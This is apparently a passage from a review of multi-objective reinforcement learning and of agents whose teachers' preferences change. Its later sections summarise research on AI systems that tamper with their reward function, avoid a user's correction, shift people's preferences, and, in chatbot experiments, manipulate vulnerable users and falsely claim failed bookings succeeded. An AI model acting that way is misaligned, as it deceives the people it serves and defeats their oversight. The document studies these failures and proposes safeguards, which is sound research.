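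Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, let the update use that answer. Their method, envelope Q-learning, searches over both the next action a′ and other weights w′ for the list of returns that is worth most under w:

target for Q(s, a, w) = r + γ × the list Q(s′, a′, w′) with the highest w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

In the example, it uses the trot, worth 320. Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind converge to the optimal value for every set of weights, and that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary Q-learning.

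In a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* with five objectives, envelope Q-learning reached an average utility of 321 over random weights, compared with 163 for the ordinary update. The standard deviations over five runs were large, at 147 and 78 respectively. In a restaurant-booking dialogue task, where users cared about success and brevity, envelope Q-learning scored 2.65 and the ordinary update scored 2.38. Both methods became less accurate as the number of optimal policies grew. In a fruit-tree task with 32 leaves, each the best choice for some weights, both were close to optimal, but with 128 leaves they missed more of the leaves.

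*Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa, 2023) makes the weights part of the state and lets them change over time. The target becomes w · r + γV(s′, w′), where w′ are the weights at the next step, and constant weights are a limiting case. The agent can then prepare for a change it expects. For example, a robot whose teacher usually wants to save energy in the evening could finish its fast errands in the afternoon.

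*Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2024) shows that an agent can benefit from preparing for preference changes. In one experiment, an agent collected boxes and water bottles on a map with two regions, earning reward for boxes in one and bottles in the other. When it used only the preference weights for its current position, it crossed between regions about 15 times per episode and earned 5.8 on average. When it simulated the next 15 steps and accounted for the regions ahead, it crossed fewer than three times and earned 6.5. The gain in reward is small compared with the variation between episodes, and the agent had a map of where its preferences would change, which human teachers rarely provide.

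### Hindsight preference replay

CAPQL is a version of soft actor-critic whose actor and critics receive the objective weights as an input. It trains on each transition only with the weights under which the agent collected it, according to *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2025). The paper's method, hindsight preference replay, adds copies of stored transitions with other weights. Each copy keeps the original state, action, next state and objective values. If a transition scores 2 on speed and −1 on energy saving, its reward is 1.4 with weights (0.8, 0.2) and 1.1 in a copy with weights (0.7, 0.3).

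The program chooses the new weights in two ways:

- **Nearby weights.** After each step, it draws up to four sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones. (This distribution produces positive numbers that add up to 1.)
- **Weights that suit the result.** After each episode, it computes the discounted return for each objective, makes these numbers positive with a smooth function called softplus, and scales them to add up to 1. If an episode earned 400 for speed and 300 for energy saving, its transitions get copies with weights of about (0.57, 0.43).

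Optional filters reject copies whose weights fit the episode's returns poorly. Copies make up between 30% and 70% of each training batch, and CAPQL's networks and losses stay the same.

Training on nearby weights does little to prepare an agent for a reversal in preferences. In the three concentration settings that Shianifar and colleagues explored, copies of a transition with a speed weight of 0.8 have speed weights with a standard deviation between about 0.06 and 0.12, so a speed weight of 0.2 is at least five standard deviations from 0.8. The agent has to learn about distant trade-offs mainly from the random weights it receives at the start of each episode.

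The rule based on returns has a weakness when one objective is a penalty, because softplus turns a large negative number into almost zero. If a low-effort episode scores 200 for speed and −5 for effort, the rule gives speed nearly all the weight, just as it would for a fast episode that took much more effort. Mixing in the original weights, which the method allows, would reduce this problem.

Shianifar and colleagues used six simulated robots with two objectives each. They trained each method for 300,000 steps with five random seeds and tested it on a fixed grid of weights. Average utility is the mean utility over this grid. Hypervolume is in millions, and higher is better.

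| Robot | Objectives | Average utility: CAPQL, with copies | Hypervolume: CAPQL, with copies | p-value for hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Speed, jump height | 2,371, 2,943 | 4.75, 7.20 | 0.075 |
| Two-legged walker | Speed, effort | 1,056, 1,321 | 1.33, 2.99 | 0.008 |
| Cheetah | Speed, effort | 1,617, 1,603 | 8.72, 5.99 | 0.035 |
| Humanoid | Speed, effort | 323, 1,613 | 0.52, 9.63 | 0.0009 |
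| Four-legged ant | Speed in two directions | 1,823, 2,061 | 3.23, 4.54 | 0.006 |
| Swimmer | Speed, effort | 22.2, 22.1 | 0.005, 0.010 | 0.29 |

The humanoid improved most, with five times the average utility. The cheetah lost 31% of its hypervolume because plain CAPQL reached further towards one extreme, although its average utility hardly changed. If we correct the p-values for six tests, the gains for the walker, humanoid and ant remain significant, but the cheetah's loss does not. The solutions also became more widely spaced on four of the six robots, so when the teacher's weights change slightly, there may be no policy that suits the new weights better.

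These results conflict with *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which found severe losses for a swimmer and a running robot. Changing the stored weights may speed up early learning but limit the final policy, and 300,000 steps is a short run for a humanoid. Neither finding is strong enough to make the technique a safe default. Yang and colleagues were already using it in 2019, training on each sampled transition with many freshly drawn sets of weights.

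### How the program finds out the current weights

A conditioned policy follows current preferences only if the weights it receives reflect them. In the simplest case, the teacher states the weights or the program reads them from a price.

Otherwise, the program can estimate the weights from comparisons. Shao, Cohen and colleagues show a user two policies and ask which is better. Their program knows the environment and the objectives but not the user's weights. With two objectives, it needs to estimate only one number. If the teacher answers by the Bradley–Terry formula and the program knows the gait scores, about 50 comparisons of the sprint with the amble are enough to estimate a speed weight of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.07. This estimate is about two standard errors below one third, where the trot would become the best gait. Comparing the trot with the amble would take about twice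 as many answers, because the difference between them depends less on the weights.

Fifty answers fit in one feedback session of the *B-Pref* setup, and the policy can change as soon as the session ends. The program still has to decide which answers are recent enough to use. Because it needs so few, it can discard old ones much more easily than a program that has to refit an entire reward network.

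People also reveal their preferences without answering queries. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, infer the weights from a person's behaviour. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose a framework that uses reactions such as facial expressions to choose among policies the agent has already learned, but they report no experiments. The agent could move to a neighbouring policy after each reaction, which would look steadier to the user but mean adapting more slowly to a large change. Harland and colleagues also point out that such a system reacts only after the user has experienced the wrong behaviour.

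Yang and colleagues tested a different kind of inference. They kept a trained policy fixed and searched for the input weights that earned the most reward in a new task, where the agent received only a single number as its reward. In a fruit-tree task that rewarded only protein, the search gave protein 96% of the weight after 15 episodes. It did worse in *Super Mario Bros.*, even with 100 episodes, and gave the most weight to the wrong objective in two of the five variants. For example, when only defeating enemies counted, the search gave that objective 23% of the weight and collecting coins 39%.

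### Dynamic preference inference

In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) train an agent to infer its own weights as it acts. A recurrent network takes the last few states and outputs a probability distribution over weights. The agent draws eight candidates from this distribution, predicts the list of returns for each, and acts on the candidate with the highest weighted value. Training makes weights more probable if they give the agent's returns a high value. Further loss terms keep the weights close to uniform when there is no evidence, align them with the returns, and make the network's predictions agree with the candidates the agent selects.

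The changes come from the environment, and no teacher is involved. In the maze task, the deadline may suddenly move closer, new hazards may appear, or each step may start to use twice as much energy. In the queueing task, the agent can wait for food or push in, and its energy may drop or the queue may grow. These events also occur during training, so the agent learns how to respond to them.

Cao and colleagues measured the average return over the first one to eight steps after each event. In the queue, their agent recovered quickly and did better than agents whose weights were fixed or set by rules. The table gives the average return and success rate over whole episodes, and includes three stronger comparisons from the appendix.

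| Agent | Queue: return, success | Maze: return, success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.2, 10% | 16.2, 1% |
| Conditioned policy, with rules setting the weights for each event | −3.5, 25% | 10.4, 0% |
| Dynamic preference inference | 10.3, 40% | 30.2, 59% |
| Trained only on a fixed weighted return | 15.0, 1% | 85.6, 0% |
| Trained only on success | −5.6, 47% | −15.3, 61% |
| Told about events, with weights updated at every step | 14.4, 49% | 40.3, 63% |

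Dynamic preference inference achieved both a reasonable return and a reasonable success rate, which neither agent trained on a single measure did. But the agent trained only on success succeeded more often in both tasks, so completing them does not require inferring weights. On a cheetah with similar events, dynamic preference inference succeeded in 81% of episodes, compared with nearly 100% for the agent told about the events. Part of dynamic preference inference's advantage over the rule-based agent may therefore be due to poor rules.

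The method can't replace a teacher's answers, because it selects weights under which the agent expects to do well, and these may not match anyone's preferences. If the robot considered both the old and the new weights, it would expect 420 from sprinting under the old weights and 360 from ambling under the new ones, so it would choose the old weights and sprint, regardless of what the teacher now wanted.

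### Compared with asking again and relabelling

With a conditioned policy, the slowest part of adaptation happens in training, before the weights change. Once the program knows the new weights, the agent can change its behaviour at the next step, without waiting for the critic to unlearn old values. Across 18 sets of weights in Li's experiments, one conditioned policy earned at most about 2% less than a policy trained separately for the same weights, and it earned more in six cases. When the weights changed every few steps within an episode, it collected rewards at almost the same rate as the separately trained policies. These were simple collecting tasks, so the result may not carry over to a walking robot.

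This speed requires extra training, because the agent has to practise trade-offs that the teacher may never adopt. The number of trade-offs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. A network doesn't need to learn each combination separately, but it has to behave well with all of them. Abels and colleagues argue against learning all the trade-offs in advance when performance during training counts, because the agent spends that time on weights that aren't in use. Better guesses about future preferences can reduce the extra training. For managing network services, *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an advantage from using an estimated distribution of preferences instead of a uniform one.

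The greater limitation is that someone has to list the objectives beforehand. Suppose the teacher begins to care about noise. The robot could tiptoe quietly, but tiptoeing scores only 1 on speed and 2 on energy saving, while the amble scores 2 and 4. No weights on those two objectives make tiptoeing the best gait, so training does not push the conditioned policy towards it. A reward model that takes states and actions as input can learn to reward quiet steps if the states include something related to noise, such as how hard the feet hit the ground. The re-query and relabel loop is slower, but it can adapt to this change.

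Learning the objectives from comparisons may make the list less restrictive. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) analyses when noisy comparisons can identify several underlying objectives and how many are needed. But answers given before preferences changed can't reveal an objective that had no influence on them.

### Using both

Pb-MORL, by Mu and colleagues, already combines a reward model for several objectives with a policy that takes the weights as an input. To follow a teacher whose preferences change unannounced, a program would also have to estimate the weights from recent answers. It could give the policy the new estimate after each feedback session and reserve slower retraining for changes in preference that no weights can fit.

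The conditioned policy could also improve the queries. Even after the agent has been sprinting for a long time, the program can briefly run the policy with the trade-off set to (0.2, 0.8) and show the teacher a competent amble. These episodes also add varied behaviour to the replay buffer.

Some answers would show that the list of objectives is incomplete. The amble beats tiptoeing on both speed and energy saving, so if the teacher repeatedly prefers tiptoeing, no positive weights can account for it. Harland and colleagues likewise suggest that adjustments to the policy could point to missing objectives. The program could then add a learned term g to the utility,

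u(s, a) = w · r(s, a) + g(s, a)

fit g to the teacher's answers, and relabel the buffer with it. The critic would need another output for g, and the policy would have to learn to tiptoe, so this part of the change would be as slow as in the ordinary loop. What the agent already knows about speed and energy would remain useful.

g is flexible enough to imitate a change of weights. If the teacher shifts from speed to energy saving, a network could learn that shift as a new objective and trigger unnecessary retraining. Fitting the weights first and penalising large values of g would make this less likely. A test would need some changepoints that change the weights on known objectives and others that introduce a new objective.

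## What the agent aims at when it follows the latest preference

The re-query loop and the conditioned policy both aim at the teacher's current preference. Relabelling the replay buffer applies that preference to past behaviour too. If a sprint earned a reward of 4.2 when the teacher wanted speed, its stored reward drops to 1.8 once the same teacher wants to save energy, even though the robot did exactly what the teacher asked at the time.

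Judging past behaviour by the teacher's latest preference is reasonable for deciding what the robot should do next, but it would be an unfair measure of how well the robot has served its teacher. It is harder to say which preference should count when the robot's behaviour can change the teacher's mind.

### Four standards for the same two steps

Suppose the teacher starts out wanting to save energy, with weights (0.2, 0.8), and the robot chooses a gait for each of two steps. Watching a trot or a sprint excites the teacher, who wants speed from then on, with weights (0.8, 0.2). An amble doesn't change the teacher's weights. On calm reflection, the teacher would weight both objectives equally. The table shows the total utility of the two steps, calculated from the earlier gait scores.

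| Plan | By the initial preference | By the preference held at each step | By the final preference | By the preference on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amble, amble | **7.2** | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Trot, sprint | 5.0 | **7.4** | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Sprint, sprint | 3.6 | 6.0 | **8.4** | 6.0 |
| Trot, trot | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 | **7.0** |

A different plan is best under each standard, and none of the five plans omitted from the table is best under any of them. Scoring each step by the preference held at the time favours a trot followed by a sprint, because the trot loses only 0.4 and leads the teacher to enjoy the sprint. Scoring both steps by the final preference favours sprinting twice, because the first sprint changes the teacher's preference and the teacher then approves of both sprints.

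We can't tell from the table which standard is right. The numbers would be the same whether the teacher had never seen the robot run and discovered a real liking for it, or was merely dazzled. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about its own examples, where a different story with the same mathematics can make objectionable influence look welcome.

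### Decision processes whose reward changes

Carroll and colleagues' formal model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to an ordinary decision process. θ covers everything that affects how the person evaluates a step, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's action can affect the next θ as well as the next state of the world. An objective for the agent therefore has to specify which θ's reward function to use for each step, and they compare eight such objectives.

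| Objective | What judges the agent's behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The preference held at each step | Can favour creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | The preference held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The preference held at the start | Can lock that preference in, or even push the person away from it |
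| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person change for the better, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The preference at each step, allowing only policies that leave the natural changes as they are | May permit little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current preference, one step at a time | Less capable, and can still favour immediate influence |
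| Privileged reward | One preference that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every preference the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | May permit nothing but inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either err towards causing undesirable influence or are too risk-averse. They show each objective failing in small, invented examples and infer, without proving it, that a straightforward solution "may not exist". They assume that the designer knows every reward function and how it changes, so better knowledge of the person wouldn't remove these failures.

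ParetoUD can be too cautious. If standing still scores 0 on speed and 5 on energy saving, a teacher with weights (0.2, 0.8) would rate it at 4.0 per step, above every gait. ParetoUD would then require the robot to stand still, even if the teacher might later want speed and rate standing still at only 1.0.

Real-time reward has the opposite problem, because it can reward the system for changing the person's preferences. In one of their examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first push at −100 and, once converted, every later one at +100, so converting him gives a higher total reward if the system plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for deterministic processes with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it,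 every optimal policy for a long enough horizon changes the person.

The gaits show how long "long enough" can be. If only a sprint can win the teacher over, sprinting for H steps earns more real-time reward than ambling when

1.8 + 4.2 × (H − 1) > 3.6 × H

which holds from five steps onwards. Planning fewer steps ahead removes this incentive but can create others. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because the loss of the user's trust comes later.

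### When the loop rewards changing the teacher

The re-query loop trains the agent as if the current reward model would last forever, then does the same with the new model after the next refit. This resembles the initial reward objective, restarted at every refit. Carroll and colleagues note that such replanning is essentially a design that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) had already analysed.

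Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also alter the reward function directly.

| How the agent values a plan | What the best plan does |
|---|---|
| By all the reward it will receive, including after changes to the reward function | Alters the reward function so that both rocks and diamonds pay |
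| By its current reward function, while predicting how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring future corrections | Neither avoids the user nor alters the reward function, and ends up collecting diamonds |

They show that an agent that ignores future corrections has no incentive to influence its reward function, assuming that the reward function judges only the state of the world and can't affect it directly. They add that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning may naturally behave this way.

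PEBBLE seems to fit this description. After relabelling, the current model supplies every reward used in the critic's target. In the two-step example, the critic would value starting with a trot at 3.2 + 3.6 = 6.8 and starting with an amble at 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2. The calculation omits the 4.2 that a converted teacher would give a sprint, so the robot ambles.

The calculation changes if the agent can observe the teacher's mood. Suppose the robot's camera shows whether the teacher is cheering, and the reward model receives the image as part of the state. If the teacher judges each moment as it happens, the model can learn that a sprint in front of a cheering teacher is worth 4.2. Relabelling keeps that value, and the critic now ranks the trot highest, at 3.2 + 4.2 = 7.4. Training then credits the trot for leading to a preference that is easier to satisfy.

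Policies that take the weights as an input can have the same problem. Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa's agent, for example, evaluates future outcomes using the weights that will apply at that time. This is harmless if the weights depend on the price of fuel, which the robot can't affect, but it amounts to optimizing real-time reward if they represent the preferences of a person who is watching the robot.

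The teacher's answers can also reward the agent for influencing the teacher, even if the agent does no planning. The teacher watches each clip before judging it, so a clip that changes the teacher's preferences in its favour is judged by the changed preferences. The reward model learns to score such clips highly, and the policy produces more of them. Carroll and colleagues therefore place Christiano and colleagues' method under final reward, though they stress that these classifications depend on simplifying assumptions.

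Selection between agents can also favour those that change human preferences. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes incentives that a short-sighted learner can't detect from those that an outer loop can. One such outer loop is population-based training, which trains many agents and copies the most successful. If engineers run ten robots for a month and keep the one with the highest ratings, they may pick the robot that changed its teacher's preferences most, even though no robot's own training rewarded this.

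Even without an incentive, the robot's behaviour affects what the program learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change the reward it learns on average. In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will say banker, which gives a reward of 10, and the father will say doctor, which gives a reward of 1, so the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. An agent that exploits such a process may even accept an outcome that is certain to be worse under every reward function it is considering.

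The re-query loop is riggable in this sense when it draws its queries from recent behaviour, because a robot that only sprints gives the teacher only sprints to compare. New answers also may not undo an accidental influence. If the robot happens to trot and the teacher comes to prefer trotting, each later feedback session confirms that preference, and the robot keeps trotting, which sustains it.

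### Models trained on users' approval

The most direct evidence comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the current model held new conversations, other language models played the users and gave the ratings, and training made well-rated replies more likely. As in the re-query loop, the chatbot always learned from fresh feedback on its latest behaviour, but there was no reward model or buffer to relabel.

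The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It learned to claim success when a booking failed. It left out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had gone through safety training.

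In another test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead.

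Most of this evidence shows the chatbot exploiting the users who rated it rather than changing them. It mostly catered to wishes they already had or hid facts from them. Only the advice setting rewarded it for changing the user, because someone who took the harmful action enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. They also found no significant increase in harm when training over up to ten steps compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training.

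The users were also simulated. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users and found that the simulated ones were more sycophantic and more eager for a relationship, and that they gave different feedback over several turns. The rates of harm in simulation are therefore a poor guide to the rates with real users.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can change real people's attitudes in ways that earn the systems approval. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The participants also rated the agreeable replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A system trained on those ratings would learn to keep giving the agreeable replies that had changed the participants' attitudes.

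It is less clear how much of today's sycophancy comes from such training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open language models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before that stage, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. The preference training used existing datasets instead of ratings from the users in the conversation, so these results don't contradict the experiments with simulated users. They do weaken the common argument, which Carroll and colleagues also make, that sycophancy is a sign of training on human approval.

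### Reasons to follow the teacher and reasons to wait

A teacher may need to watch the agent to find out what to ask for. Someone who wants speed, for example, may not notice that the robot shakes the floor until they see it sprint. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues value human feedback during training because people can correct the reward when the agent finds a way to score well without doing what they intended.

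An agent that keeps to the initial preference does not adapt when the user's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the early preferences of a user called Charlie. The chatbot would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that Charlie would otherwise have come to question. The agent that avoids the user to keep collecting rocks is more worrying, because it prevents the user from correcting a mistake.

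But the latest answers may reflect a passing mood. Carroll and colleagues point out that current reward-learning methods don't separate lasting preferences from biases, emotions or hunger. A teacher might choose the calmer clip only because they are tired. The methods that adapt fastest are also the most affected by a session with a tired teacher. If all sessions are the same size, that session makes up a tenth of the data when the program keeps ten sessions, a fifth when it keeps five, and all of it when the program has just discarded the old answers.

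People also sometimes want protection from their later preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then asks it to order fast food. Her latest preference is clear, but she had asked the assistant to ignore it.

A long series of consistent answers doesn't show what caused a preference to change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both. If a robot has shown its teacher only sprints for a month, the teacher's growing taste for speed could come from that exposure or from a preference the teacher already had.

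### Safeguards on accepting a change

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both at each step and in total. A robot's program could use similar limits to decide when to confirm a change with the teacher. After each refit, and before relabelling, it would compare the old and new reward models on a fixed set of clips. A full switch from speed to energy saving lowers the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the sprint to the amble from 86% to 14%. If the limit were 20 points per session, the program would pause and repeat the question on another day. A drift of five points per session would stay within that limit but reach a total limit of 40 points after eight sessions.

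The limits should make the agent ask the teacher about a change, not block it, because blocking would also prevent the teacher from correcting a mistake. A request to stop should take effect immediately. Waiting probably does little harm for tastes that change slowly, because in *PRISM-X*, models fine-tuned on people's preferences still did better than the base model two years later.

*Constructive Alignment* measures the shift in a person's preferences against a baseline of how they would have developed under a different policy. Nobody can observe this baseline for the same teacher, but similar teachers who judge recorded clips and never work with the robot could provide an estimate. Everitt and colleagues analyse a stricter version, in which the agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting instead. The agent then gains nothing by shifting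 its actual teacher's preferences, but it needs a good model of how that teacher would have answered under the safe policy.

The program can keep old answers even if it no longer uses them to fit the reward model. Each answer should be stored with its date, the teacher's name, and a note of what the robot had been doing. If a sudden change in the answers turns out to be due to the teacher's fatigue, the program can refit the model without that session and relabel again. Saved copies of earlier reward models also allow a rough version of the ParetoUD test. Before adopting a new policy, the program can check whether any earlier model scores it below leaving the robot switched off. If one does, the program can ask the teacher. This check covers only preferences the teacher has already had.

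**The supervisor can judge behaviour that the agent did not choose to show.** *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor judges by drawing the two independently from the same policy. Suppose the robot sprints, and this puts its supervisor in a mood to approve of everything. With ordinary feedback, the sprint gets credit for that approval. With decoupled approval, the supervisor judges an independently drawn action, which may just as well be an amble, so training doesn't systematically reinforce the sprint for the mood it caused.

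If a robot nearly always sprints, clips sampled independently from its policy would still mostly show sprinting, so the program also needs to mix in older clips or clips of a conditioned policy running under other weights. None of this helps if watching a clip makes the teacher prefer the behavior it shows, because the teacher has to watch the clip to judge it.
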